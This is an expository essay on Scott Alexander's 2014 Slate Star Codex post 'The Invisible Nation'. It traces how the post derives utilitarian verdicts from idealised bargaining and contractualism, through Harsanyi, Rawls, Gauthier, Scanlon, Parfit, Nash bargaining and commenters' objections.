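# Scott Alexander's essay "The Invisible Nation" and its case for reconciling utilitarianism with contractualism

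## The ideas behind the essay, up to July 2014

*The Invisible Nation* is an essay in moral philosophy that the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 24 August 2014. Its thesis is that morality consists of the agreements people would reach if they had solved every coordination problem. On this account, utilitarianism is a good approximation to those agreements, but the agreements are more basic.

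Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one that produces the greatest total well-being or preference satisfaction. If a utilitarian doctor could use the last dose of a drug to save either one patient or five, she would save the five. Contractualism is the view that moral rules are the ones that people would agree to under suitable conditions. Alexander uses the word broadly to include theories of bargaining.

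The essay also borrows two terms from economics. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off, as when two children swap sandwiches and each prefers the new one. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. For example, a baker's new oven might earn $100 a week but deprive the upstairs neighbour of sleep worth $60. If the baker pays the neighbour $60, the change becomes a Pareto improvement, and the essay depends heavily on that conversion. Finally, the veil of ignorance means choosing rules without knowing which person one will be. Someone who cuts a cake without knowing which slice they will get has a good reason to cut it evenly.

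### Agreement as a source of morality

The social contract began as an argument about government. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that rational people without a state would all authorise a single absolute ruler for the sake of peace. John Locke argued in 1690 that they would accept only a limited government. Locke's contractors know everything about themselves, including their sex and wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Original Position* explains that women and propertyless men could therefore rationally sign away their political rights, because even a government run by rich men is better for them than no government. So an agreement can leave every party better off and still preserve the inequality that existed before it.

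The economist John Harsanyi removed that inequality by having people choose without knowing their own place in society. He gave the argument in two pages of *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and restated it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In a society of n people, uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i in situation x. Someone choosing between situations doesn't know which of the n people they will be, so Harsanyi gives them an equal chance, 1/n, of being each one. They would take on that person's tastes as well as their income, so a chance of being a monk is a chance of enjoying the monastery as the monk does.

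On the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational chooser ranks options by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Every probability here is 1/n, so:

expected utility of x = (1/n) × [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)]

That is the average utility in the society. The chooser picks the situation with the highest average, which is also the one with the highest total if n is the same in every situation. (If n can vary, someone has to decide whether to include merely possible people in the lottery, a question Carl Shulman took up in blog posts in 2012.) In a society of three, utilities of 1, 9 and 11 average 7, so the chooser prefers them to 5, 6 and 7, which average 6. Ordinary prudence and ignorance lead the chooser to the utilitarian ranking, without any need for benevolence.

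The argument assumes that utilities are comparable between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where this assumption enters, using a society of two people, Ann and Bob, who are dividing fruit. Ann's scale runs from 0 for a coconut, which she likes least, to 1 for a banana, with an apple at some point a in between. The chooser has to convert her scale to a common one. If the chooser values being Ann with a banana at v and being Ann with a coconut at w, then being Ann with an apple is worth a(v − w) + w. With a at 0.6 and w at 0, the apple is worth 0.6 if v is 1, but 0.3 if v is 0.5. The chooser must convert the value of Bob's strawberry in the same way before taking the average. Ann and Bob's choices among fruit don't determine v and w.

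Utility in this sense describes choices under risk, and it can also differ from well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that if utility rises with the square root of well-being, the sum of utilities is higher for two people at 5 each than for one at 10 and one at 0. A classical utilitarian, who adds up well-being, would rank the two outcomes equally.

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, questions two other parts of the argument. One is the step from "I have no idea who I will be" to "I have an equal chance of being anyone", which rests on an old and much disputed principle that Laplace used. The other is a hidden premise that all impartial choosers would make the same comparisons between lives. If they differ, each ends up with their own utilitarian formula, and Mongin concludes that the theorem cannot get all the way from impartiality to utilitarianism.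 That seems right, but anyone who grants the shared comparisons and the equal chances still has very little room to reject average utilitarianism.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls kept the veil of ignorance but rejected average utilitarianism. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everyone wants and is ignorant only of which person they are, whereas Rawls's parties know no particular facts about anyone's desires or about their own society. One reason to exclude desires is that they may come from injustice. For example, a chooser who weighs the preferences of a segregated society gives weight to its racial prejudice.

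Rawls also denied that the parties should use probabilities. He had them follow maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best, so they would choose 5, 6 and 7 over 1, 9 and 11 in the example above. (Rawls measured positions by goods such as liberties and income, so the numbers are only an analogy.) Rawls knew that maximin is a terrible general rule for gambling. Someone following it would choose a gamble between 0.01 and 1 over a gamble between 0 and 100. But he claimed that the parties' choice is special, because they make it once, cannot renegotiate it, and stake on it everything they might turn out to care about. He thought that a person who would risk the freedom to practise their religion for a chance of more income does not understand what it is to have a religion. The parties would therefore secure equal basic liberties first, and then allow only those economic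 inequalities that most benefit the worst off.

Harsanyi's defenders can reasonably answer that if losing one's religious freedom is that bad, the utility numbers should already reflect that, and extra caution counts the same fear twice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi here. But the reply works only if a single number can represent everything at stake for a person, and Rawls would not accept that.

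In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier returned to people who know who they are. The book is the main modern statement of contractarianism, the version of contract theory in which self-interested people bargain from their actual positions. Suppose two people can earn $100 together, while on their own one would earn $20 and the other nothing. Gauthier measures each party's concession as a share of the most that party could have hoped to gain, and asks that the largest such share be as small as possible. If both value every dollar equally, they split the $80 surplus evenly and end up with $60 and $40. The $20 difference reflects the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

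Gauthier held that no one may start bargaining with anything they gained by making others worse off, so a robber cannot bargain with his loot. He also argued that people benefit from keeping agreements, because others can partly tell who will honour a deal and offer their best deals to those people. The theory's drawback is that it excludes anyone with nothing to offer, which Gauthier accepted.

T. M. Scanlon dropped self-interest as the basis for contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals' complaints can count against a principle, and they cannot be added together. In Scanlon's best-known case, a technician lies trapped under equipment at a television station, in great pain, during a World Cup match. Freeing him now means cutting off the broadcast for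 fifteen minutes. No viewer has a complaint as strong as his, so the station must free him however many millions are watching. A utilitarian who adds up small annoyances will leave him there if the audience is large enough. This is probably the hardest case for any attempt to reconcile the two traditions, since Scanlon built his theory to avoid the adding across people that Harsanyi derived.

Derek Parfit nonetheless argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best version of contractualism supports rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would make things go best. He started from the Kantian formula that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Each person has strong impartial reasons to will the principles that would make things go best. Some people would bear heavy costs under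 those principles, but Parfit held that even they could rationally accept them, just as a person could rationally either give up their life to save several strangers or refuse to. Any other principles would make things go worse, and somebody would have decisive reason not to will them. The principles that would make things go best are therefore the only ones everyone could rationally will. Parfit also urged Scanlon to allow different people's complaints to be added together.

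The weak point is the claim about people who would lose out, which depends on their having impartial reasons. Parfit's conclusion resembles Alexander's, but a self-interested bargainer of Gauthier's kind has no obvious reason to accept Parfit's conclusion.

### Alexander's own problem

Alexander approached these questions as a utilitarian who had started to find the theory disappointing. In *Whose Utilitarianism?*, posted on Slate Star Codex in April 2013, he complained that utilitarianism needs a "superstructure" of added rules. These rules have to settle which of a person's conflicting desires are their real preferences, and how to add preferences up. They also have to block the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller happy one, and Pascal's Mugging, in which a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff outweighs every other consideration.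 Alexander thought that with enough ingenuity he could write rules to fit his moral intuitions. But then the rules would depend on his intuitions, and someone with other intuitions could write other rules. Utilitarianism can't determine which set is correct, because it gives no verdicts until the rules are in place.

His test case was a future society whose members spend their lives wireheading (stimulating their brains' pleasure centres directly) and have engineered away every other desire. A visiting scientist can either build them a better machine or restore their capacity for art and love. Alexander thought utilitarianism favoured the machine, but found that he did not care. Nintil's *The Ethics of Scott Alexander*, a dated collection of his writings on the subject, includes a comment he made under the post. He had hoped that the single word "utilitarianism" would generate an elegant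 moral system that anyone could converge on, but found he had to enter his intuitions "by hand".

The same post contains a first sketch of the remedy. Alice builds abortion clinics and burns down churches, while Bob builds churches and burns down clinics. If they could trust each other, they would soon sign a truce. A billion people divided along the same lines could never negotiate one, but each of them could imagine the contract they would all sign if they coordinated perfectly, and then keep to it. Alexander did not think the better-armed side would get better terms, because enough people on both sides already believe in respecting others' preferences. This is a weakness if the aim is to ground morality, since the equality in the contract comes from moral beliefs the signatories already held. The sketch also leaves out some people, such as the wireheaders, with whom Alexander's contract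 was "no contract".

A year later he approached agreement through Kant. *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* (May 2014) starts from Kant's claim that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Alexander, who says he is no Kant scholar, changes the case. Captors tell a prisoner of war that if the prisoner points out an enemy general's headquarters, they will kill her with a single missile, and that otherwise they will destroy the whole capital with a nuclear bomb. A lie would save her this once. But if everyone knew that prisoners lie, the captors would not ask, and they would destroy the city. On this reading, Kant's rule forbids acts that make positive-sum bargains, deals from which both sides gain, impossible. This is close to Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements.

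It is hard to say which rule an act follows. Levi, a left-wing restaurant owner, fires a waiter for being homophobic. If his rule is "fire people whose politics you reject", then right-wing owners will do the same, and everyone loses half their job opportunities. Levi can answer that his rule is only "fire homophobes", which harms nobody on his side. Alexander's solution was to universalise the method of picking rules as well as the rule itself, so that if Levi may choose a principle that happens to suit him, his opponents may too. This answers Levi, but not a tyrant who is strong enough to ignore retaliation and can kill the philosopher who objects. Alexander could only suggest a veil of ignorance in response to the tyrant, which returns him to the difficulty with Locke's contract. If people bargain from their actual positions, the tyrant gets whatever his strength lets him demand. A veil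 removes that advantage by stipulation, but then someone has to explain why the tyrant should care what they would have chosen behind it.

Alexander was unsure whether consequentialism supports universal rules or the other way round. He preferred to put consequentialism first, then universalizability, then any particular version of utilitarianism. That way, people could settle whether to count pleasure or preferences by asking what everyone would agree to. He ended by saying he was still confused.

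*Meditations on Moloch*, published on 30 July 2014, is about why real people fail to reach such agreements. Its central idea is the multipolar trap, a competition in which whoever sacrifices some other value gets ahead, until everyone has sacrificed it and no one is ahead. In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, less $1 for every farm that pollutes, and a filter costs $300. If all of them run filters, each makes $700. A farmer who switches off the filter makes $999 while the rest make $699, so the others have reason to copy him, and once they all do, they make nothing. An outsider with power over the whole lake could easily fix this, but a central coordinator brings the risk of Stalin, according to a passage excerpted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*. The August essay starts by imagining a world, which Alexander named the Economists'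 Paradise, where the traps have been solved without a tyrant.

Alexander wrote *The Invisible Nation* without having read Gauthier, the philosopher closest to his subject. In a note at the start, he says that Gauthier may already have done the job much better, and that he wanted to write down his own version first to avoid drifting towards the consensus. Gauthier would not let the tyrant bring gains from coercion into the bargain, but Gauthier's critics have questioned whether a tyrant has any reason to accept that restriction.

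## How the essay gets utilitarian verdicts from ideal bargaining

In the Economists' Paradise, every transaction is voluntary and honest, everyone keeps their agreements, and nobody uses force. People make every Pareto improvement. If a change would only be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, the winners actually compensate the losers, and the change goes ahead. Alexander opens the essay, on Slate Star Codex, by placing this world between two others. A "Libertarians' Paradise", which only rules out force, could still contain prisoner's dilemmas, in which each person does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A "Utilitarians' Paradise" would be better than the Economists' Paradise, because in the Economists' Paradise people with more money and power still get more of what they want.

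Alexander thought that people could create the Economists' Paradise just by all following the right rules, without new wealth or technology. Even a silly rule can help. For example, China and Japan both claim the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, and flipping a coin for them would be better than fighting a world war.

Alexander's first test is world hunger. He puts the cost of ending it at $50 billion a year, and supposes that half of the billion people in the First World would each give $2 a week. That would raise $52 billion a year (500 million × $2 × 52), slightly more than the cost. Coordination matters because one person's $104 a year makes no visible difference to world hunger, but a pledge that takes effect only if half a billion people sign it does.

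A commenter called blacktrance, who defends contractarianism, objected that some people in rich countries would refuse to pay. Alexander replied that his figures require only half of them to pay. But another commenter, Douglas Knight, saw a difficulty in relying on money from people who already care about hungry strangers. If the bargain has to explain why people should care about each other, including their existing concern may count the same interest twice. Suppose two villages are equally hungry, and foreign donors have seen photographs of only one. The bargain would count that village's hunger twice, through the villagers' preferences and the donors', but the other village's hunger only once. A utilitarian who adds up well-being would treat the villages alike. Leaving out charitable preferences would solve this, but it would also remove most of the $52 billion.

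### Paying a bully to stop

If most people dislike bullying, they can agree not to do it and to ostracise anyone who does. A bully who faces losing contact with most of humanity will apologise and sign the agreement. In part III, Alexander considers a harder case. Jocks bully Nerds, have no fear of being bullied themselves, and don't care if Nerds shun them, so ostracism no longer works. But if bullying hurts the Nerd more than it helps the Jock, a deal can benefit both. Nerds can fix the Jocks' computers in exchange for not being bullied, or pay them to stop.

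The commenter Sniffnoy complained that weighing a bully's gain against a victim's loss assumes a common scale of utility. Another commenter, blacktrance, replied with an example. Suppose bullying is worth $50 to the bully and costs the victim $100. If the victim pays the bully $60 to stop, the bully is $10 better off and the victim is $40 better off. Each of them compares only their own options, so nobody has to compare the bully's pleasure with the victim's pain. Sniffnoy agreed that this seemed to avoid the problem.

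More generally, if bullying is worth b dollars to the bully and costs the victim c dollars, any payment between b and c leaves both better off. Such a payment exists only if c is greater than b. Bargaining therefore stops the bullying exactly when the bullying does more harm than good, if dollars are a good measure of both. Alexander remarked that this "looks a lot like (naive) utilitarianism".

Dollars are a bad measure of harm if the victim is poor. If she has only $30, she can't offer the $50 the bully wants, so the bullying continues, although it hurts her as much as before. Its cost to her can still be $100, because blacktrance defines that cost as what someone would have to pay her to put up with it, which can be more than she owns. The outcome therefore depends on the starting position, even if people make every deal available to them. If the bully needs her permission, the bullying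 doesn't happen, because he won't pay $100 for something worth $50 to him, but if she has to buy him off, it continues because she doesn't have $50.

One commenter suggested renaming the place the Coasean Paradise, after the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that frictionless bargaining reaches an efficient result no matter who holds the legal right at the start. This works only if the parties can afford to pay, a limit Alexander accepted. If Nerds have no resources, or too few left after more important purchases, the bullying may continue, and his Paradise starts to differ from the utilitarian one.

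Paying people not to hurt you normally encourages others to threaten you, but Alexander assumes that nobody in the Paradise blackmails anyone and that Jocks charge only enough to make up for what they lose by giving up bullying. An anonymous commenter still called the result "(potentially) more efficient bullying". Alexander's account is also inconsistent, because by definition nobody in the Paradise uses force, yet he sets the price by what Jocks would gain from beating up Nerds. If Jocks cannot use force, they can charge only for giving up insults and the like.

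Jason GL asked what makes a payment "fair". Alice has a banana worth $4 to her and $16 to Carl, so any price in between benefits both. The arithmetic mean is $10 and the geometric mean is $8. If Carl is too hungry to walk a mile to the next seller, Alice may get $15 and keep $11 of the $12 gain. Jason GL worried that such advantages compound, because a richer Alice can drive a harder bargain next time. blacktrance pointed out that Carl still gains from the sale.

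Under Alexander's rule for the Jocks, sellers charge only their own costs, so the banana would sell for $4 and Carl would get the whole gain. The rule is appealing when applied to bullies because most people already think a bully deserves nothing, but it has no obvious appeal when applied to an honest fruit seller. So the "fair" rate seems to rely on a moral judgement that the bargaining hasn't produced.

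### Signing before anyone knows their place

Alexander's next example is a society with one runaway trolley a day. It always heads for ten people on Track A, and the driver can divert it to Track B, where it will kill one. In the morning, the eleven people don't know which track they will be on. Each has a 10/11 chance of surviving if the driver diverts the trolley and a 1/11 chance if she doesn't. All eleven therefore sign a pact asking her to divert it, which is also what a utilitarian would do, and each agrees in advance to give up their right to life if they end up on Track B.

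This is Harsanyi's argument with survival in place of utility. The chances don't have to be exactly equal. Someone with a chance q of being the person on Track B survives with probability 1 − q if the driver diverts the trolley and q if she doesn't. They will therefore sign as long as q is below one half. A track worker who spends every day on Track B will refuse, and the other ten can hardly offer enough money to change the worker's mind.

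The same method might help Nerds who have nothing the Jocks want. Alexander proposes asking everyone at the age of two, when they can't tell which group they will join. If bullying does more harm than good, the toddlers will sign a pact against it. But if white children bully black children, white toddlers already know they are white, so Alexander moves the signing to the womb, where it is too dark to see skin colour. He presents this partly as a joke, and notes that such deep ignorance can be exploited. For all a fetus knows, Lizardmen rule the world and torture any human who didn't promise in the womb to help create Lizardmen if none existed. A frightened fetus might make that promise, then be born into a world without Lizardmen and have to help create them. Alexander admits that the theory has holes, and claims only that the Paradise might be enough, in principle, to derive the veil of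 ignorance.

Fronken, another commenter, thought the utilitarian result came entirely from the veil, which makes everyone value everyone's utility equally: "This is a property of the Veil of Ignorance, not of economics." Fronken is right that the equality comes from the veil. Each time someone's knowledge blocked the agreement, Alexander moved the signing back to before they had it. The definition of the Paradise doesn't require that, and perfect bargainers who know they are Jocks will bargain for the interests of Jocks. The Paradise does contribute enforcement, which the pact needs because the person who ends up on Track B will want to break it. The commuters' ignorance could also be real, which would make their pact a kind of insurance, but nobody has ever been able to sign a contract before having a race.

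An adult Jock, blacktrance objected, can say that the contract doesn't bind him because he never agreed to it and it doesn't benefit him now. Alexander answered that, as a principle of decision theory, people should act as if they had made every contract they would have made had they known about it. He said that people who accept this principle do better than people who don't.

His purest example was a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay up on tails. You had no chance to commit yourself beforehand. Paying now gets you nothing, but before the toss, being the kind of person who pays was worth

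0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

Being the kind of person who refuses to pay was worth nothing. In Alexander's analogy, birth is the coin toss, and the Jock who gives up bullying is like the person who pays after tails.

People disagree about whether to pay. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends keeping the money. So does evidential decision theory, which is based on what a choice is evidence for. Updateless decision theory, which favors the policy that looked best before any news arrived, recommends paying. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* made much the same complaint as blacktrance, asking why anyone should stick to an agreement they never made.

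In response to Alexander, blacktrance used the example of Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert and gets a lift only if the driver believes he will pay on arrival. It makes sense for the hitchhiker to commit to paying before he gets the lift. But people who already know their place in life are like a hitchhiker who has reached town without promising anything and would gain nothing by committing to pay then.

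This reply is strong, because Nesov's payers do better only because Omega rewards people for how they would behave in the other case. Nobody rewards a fetus for being someone who would keep an unsigned pact. Alexander tried to supply the missing reward in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a later Slate Star Codex post. In it, a poor person tells a rich one: before God decided which of us would be rich, I resolved to give you charity if our places were reversed, provided I predicted that you would do the same for me. Alexander thought that people who would pay Omega might pay here too, if they overlooked some complications. One is surely that ordinary people can't predict each other as Omega can.

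Four decades before the essay, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a deeper objection against Rawls. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday I don't know what my painting is worth and would sell it for $100, and on Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed on Monday. Taken literally, Alexander's principle seems to require the sale.

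Dworkin's other example is a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One player expects to win and refuses to abandon the hand. The others can tell him that he would have agreed to do so before the game, but this only draws attention to the fairness of the solution, which is the real argument. A utilitarian can likewise say that diverting the trolley is right because ten deaths are worse than one, and that an imaginary pact adds nothing. This objection threatens Alexander's claim that the agreements are more basic than utilitarianism, and his decision-theoretic principle doesn't answer it. Even if people should honour contracts they would have made, the reasons for making them might still be the real source of the morality.

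### Holdouts and victims

In part IV, Alexander returns to universalizability. He now says that universal rules matter because they are the agreements that everyone or nearly everyone would sign. This helps determine which rule an act follows. When a policeman overpowers a criminal, the rule might be that police may overpower criminals or that anyone may overpower anyone. People would sign the first rule and reject the second.

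A stubborn person might still refuse to sign an agreement. Everyone else could exclude him from the pact against murder until he signs, but Alexander thought this sounded too much like blackmail. He preferred to imagine a hundred agreements and a hundred blocs, each with 1% of the population and each opposed to a different one of the agreements. Every agreement works best if everybody joins, so each bloc drops its own objection in return for the other 99 dropping theirs. How strongly people feel affects the outcome, much as it would for a utilitarian, because a bloc will refuse the trade if it hates its one agreement more than it values the other 99 together.

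Such trading could produce a patchwork in which neighbours have signed different agreements, one big pact, or a few basic rules for everyone with stricter ones for smaller communities. Alexander expected real people to reject the patchwork and settle for simpler rules that they could remember and enforce, because under the patchwork they would have to check a list to know whether a stranger had agreed not to murder them.

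The hundred blocs are conveniently symmetrical, since each has as much to give as to gain. Blacktrance argued that two groups might agree on every policy except a universal basic income, which only one of them wants, so that neither has a concession to trade. Or two people might each believe that only they may touch a holy object. Alexander replied that they could compromise, for example by letting nobody have it, unless the object mattered more to them than everything else they believed in, which he thought extremely rare. The basic income is also a weak counterexample, since the groups could agree on a smaller one. But the wider objection holds, because most people don't have equal amounts to give and to gain.

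Such bargaining can also work against a single victim. Fazathra imagined someone, A, who badly wants to torture and kill another person, V. Everybody else loses little if V dies, so A compensates them for adding an exception to the ban on torture and murder that lets A torture and kill V. Fazathra said that if A and V are large groups instead, the result is total war. Tom Hunt answered that a morality for humans needn't accommodate every conceivable agent. Fazathra replied that sadistic killers and genocidal groups are human.

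The outcome depends on V's disagreement point, which is V's position if there is no agreement. If V would be safe from A, the others can't sell that safety, and A has to meet V's own price. If A would be free to attack, V needs the others' protection and may have to outbid A for it. A rich V might manage that, but a poor V probably won't, even with far more to lose. A utilitarian would compare the losses and ignore V's wealth. Alexander could appeal to the rule that nobody in the Paradise uses force, but then V's right not to be attacked is part of the starting position, and the bargaining doesn't explain it.

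### Which bargain?

Many outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Blake Riley commented that a contractualist needs a way to choose among them, and that this is another form of the utilitarian's problem of how to weight different people's utilities. Riley suggested the Nash bargaining solution, which the economist Ken Binmore has defended as the only coherent contractualist position, with the status quo as its starting point.

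Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. If their utilities from a deal are u₁ and u₂, and their disagreement point is d₁ and d₂, the solution is the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Nash derived this from a few conditions. No other available deal can be better for both people, and if their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. The result must stay the same if options they wouldn't have chosen are removed, or if either person's utility is measured on a different scale.

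If money measures utility well for both bargainers, they split the profit equally. For the banana, the product of their gains is (p − 4) × (16 − p), where p is the price. It peaks at 36 when the price is $10, compared with 32 at $8 and 11 at $15. By the same rule, the bullying victim who has enough money pays $75, and she and the bully each gain $25. That is more than blacktrance's $60 and the $50 that Alexander considered fair.

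The solution can differ from utilitarianism. Suppose, for example, that two people can choose only between utilities of (10, 1) and (5, 5), and get nothing if they disagree.

| Outcome | Sum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 11 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 |

(10, 1) has the larger sum, but (5, 5) has the larger product. Nash also allowed lotteries between outcomes, but they make little difference here because the bargainers would accept only a one-in-eight chance of (10, 1).

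Either of two changes to the example reverses the choice. If the first person can transfer utility to the second one for one, they will pick (10, 1) and share the total, ending up with 5.5 each. Bargainers who can compensate each other freely have reason to make the total as large as possible before dividing it, which is why the bullying case gives a utilitarian result when the victim can pay. Suppose instead that they can't transfer anything, but the first person would get 4 without a deal. The products become 6 × 1 = 6 and 1 × 5 = 5, so the Nash solution switches to (10, 1), and the weaker party loses four-fifths of their utility because the stronger one has a better alternative. Someone who has less to fear from failure can press for better terms, an edge that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) calls a threat advantage.

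Rationality alone doesn't single out Nash's rule either. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of conditions also leads to a unique solution. Under Nash's rule, adding options that all favour one person can leave that person worse off. Gauthier's rule avoids this, but it can give smaller groups reason to renegotiate their shares among themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution is clearly best, and choosing one commits a theorist to particular moral judgements.

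Alexander conceded in the essay that game theory often has no single correct answer. He hoped that if a way of negotiating left nobody happy, everyone would agree to stop using it. Riley replied that one person might be doing well out of it while the rest did terribly, and that person would not agree to stop. Eleven days after the essay, in Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014), Alexander wrote that a king who gains from oppressing others, and whom almost nobody can oppress, might reasonably refuse to sign.

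## Utilitarianism as an approximation, and the revisions critics forced

Even people who agreed on how to bargain would have to remember what they had agreed. In the Economists' Paradise there could be millions of agreements, and neighbours could be bound by different ones. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagines that each person's soul visits the Paradise in a dream and settles a perfect set of rules with all the other souls. Towards dawn they realise that they will forget nearly everything on waking, so they frantically condense the rules into a few sentences. These tell people to follow their intuitive sense of niceness, do as they would be done by, and try to maximise utility. They also allow people to treat badly anyone who treats them badly, but not to the point of murder.

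Utilitarianism is therefore one of several summaries of the agreements. Others are deontology, which tells people to follow duties such as not killing, and virtue ethics, which tells them to cultivate good character. Alexander thought utilitarianism was an especially good summary but still too hard to compute exactly.

Some of the rules could be state laws. Alexander saw no objection in principle to a perfect state enforcing the correct morality, because if taking away everyone's freedom is immoral, such a state wouldn't do it. He gave four practical reasons for leaving many rules to conscience. First, someone has to judge who broke a rule, so either the judge's biases affect the verdict or the law needs a two-thousand-page definition of niceness. Second, enforcement is expensive. In his example, someone who didn't say "please" when asking for the salt is arrested, spends two weeks in jail,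 goes through a trial with celebrity lawyers, and is sentenced to twelve milliseconds. Third, real legislators take bribes and hate each other. Fourth, a state with the power to enforce good rules can also use it to rob and kill people. A rule should become law only if the benefits of enforcing it outweigh these problems.

The commenter Emily H. doubted that even a perfect government should enforce everything. To punish lying, it would need massive surveillance, and it would still struggle to tell someone who lied about the day of a meeting from someone who mixed up Wednesday and Thursday.

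Alexander thought utilitarianism sounded too much like maths to inspire anyone, so he ended by picturing the whole arrangement as the Invisible Nation, a republic to which good people could be loyal. A wiser, stronger version of each person sits in its incorruptible legislature and fights to make that person's preferences law. America, Canada and Russia are its provinces, meant to carry out its laws as best they can, though some seem to be in revolt. Citizens can only guess at the laws, but they guess better as they learn more about each other.

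Alexander thought he had accidentally rederived coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this proposal, a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree. Extrapolating wishes in this way differs from bargaining. If Ann wants to drink from a glass that she doesn't know is poisoned, extrapolation replaces her wish with the one she would have if she knew. But if Ann and Bob both want the last banana, and would still want it however much they learned, extrapolation does not resolve the conflict. Bargaining can, for example by having Ann take the banana and pay Bob, although the terms then depend on what each can do without a deal.

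The Invisible Nation mixes the two methods, because the legislators are wiser than the people they represent but advocate for those people's preferences. Alexander doesn't say what a legislator should do about a preference she thinks is mistaken. Another commenter, Arthur B., applied the methods to separate cases, arguing that one person programming an all-powerful AI could do no better than use their own extrapolated volition. A group, he argued, would have to negotiate, and the outcome would probably reflect each faction's power.

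### A level below utilitarianism

The philosopher R. M. Hare had treated utilitarianism as the foundation of morality. In his two-level theory, people mostly live by simple rules and good habits, and reason as utilitarians when the rules conflict or seem to go wrong. For example, a trolley driver following a rule against killing would not touch the switch, but she would divert the trolley if she counted the deaths.

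Alexander suggested that contractualism might lie one level below utilitarianism and could settle questions he had earlier complained utilitarianism leaves open. He still believed that a clever enough person could write a book of consistent answers to them. But he thought the writer would need some other standard for choosing the answers, just as God couldn't have used biblical principles to decide what to put in the Bible. That standard could be what everyone would agree to.

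Alexander admitted that calling utilitarianism an approximation of contractualism is "kind of annoying", since the next theorist can call contractualism a mere heuristic for something else, but he defended the idea as useful. If utilitarianism is the approximation, though, people should correct it when the two theories disagree. In the bullying example, Alexander instead changed the bargain until it gave the utilitarian answer. He therefore needs cases in which the contract corrects utilitarianism, and he offered four puzzles.

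One question is whether people ought to turn the universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Alexander asked, "would you sign that contract?" The contractarian blacktrance answered yes, and pointed out that some people would sign and others wouldn't. Alexander replied that those who wanted hedonium could have it and everyone else could go without. A utilitarianism that adds up pleasure, by contrast, would turn the objectors into hedonium too.

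Another puzzle is whether it is wrong to kill someone painlessly if nobody will miss them. People would surely sign a pact against it. But one commenter noted that utilitarians hardly need the pact, because death deprives the victim of any good the rest of their life would have held. Another commenter, Vulture, suggested a harder version in which the victim's future would be neutral or bad on balance.

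The third is the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population can be better than a smaller and much happier one. Ten billion people with 100 units of well-being each have one trillion units in total, while two trillion people with 1 unit each have two trillion, so a utilitarian who maximises the total must prefer the second world. Alexander expected people negotiating over the population level to reject this conclusion. That is likely if the negotiators are the ten billion, but less obvious if the two trillion can vote.

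Finally, people may be able to rank outcomes without measuring them. Someone can know that a stubbed toe is worse than a speck of dust in the eye but have no idea how many times worse. Alexander thought this was a severe problem for utilitarianism but not for contracts. But his trolley pact is a contract about risks, and people need more than a ranking of outcomes to decide whether to sign one. *Lessons from economics* explains that expected utility theory defines utility by a person's preferences among gambles. If someone is indifferent between the certainty of a speck and a 1-in-50 chance of a stubbed toe, then under this theory the toe is 50 times as bad for them. Sniffnoy made the same point, and thought the real difficulty was still how to compare one person's utility with another's.

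Alexander wasn't sure that he had solved any of the four problems. He suspected that contractualism might just be harder to model, making it easier to imagine that they had gone away. His post *Bottomless Pits Of Suffering* discusses cases in which everyone must sacrifice forever for something that can absorb any amount of help, which is how many puzzles about adding up utility treat potential people. He wrote that contractualism scared him a little because it gave "too easy an out".

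### Torture and dust specks

The essay once included another puzzle, which the researcher Carl Shulman persuaded Alexander to abandon. Shulman's comments on Slate Star Codex quote the original wording of three passages that Alexander later changed or removed. In the passage that changed least, Alexander had written that there was "a consensus" on something like Hare's theory among rationalists, the online community in which he and Yudkowsky wrote. Shulman disagreed, citing Alexander's own survey, and the essay now attributes the view to "many rationalists". Alexander didn't mark the changes, and a commenter called RCF asked him to label his edits more clearly.

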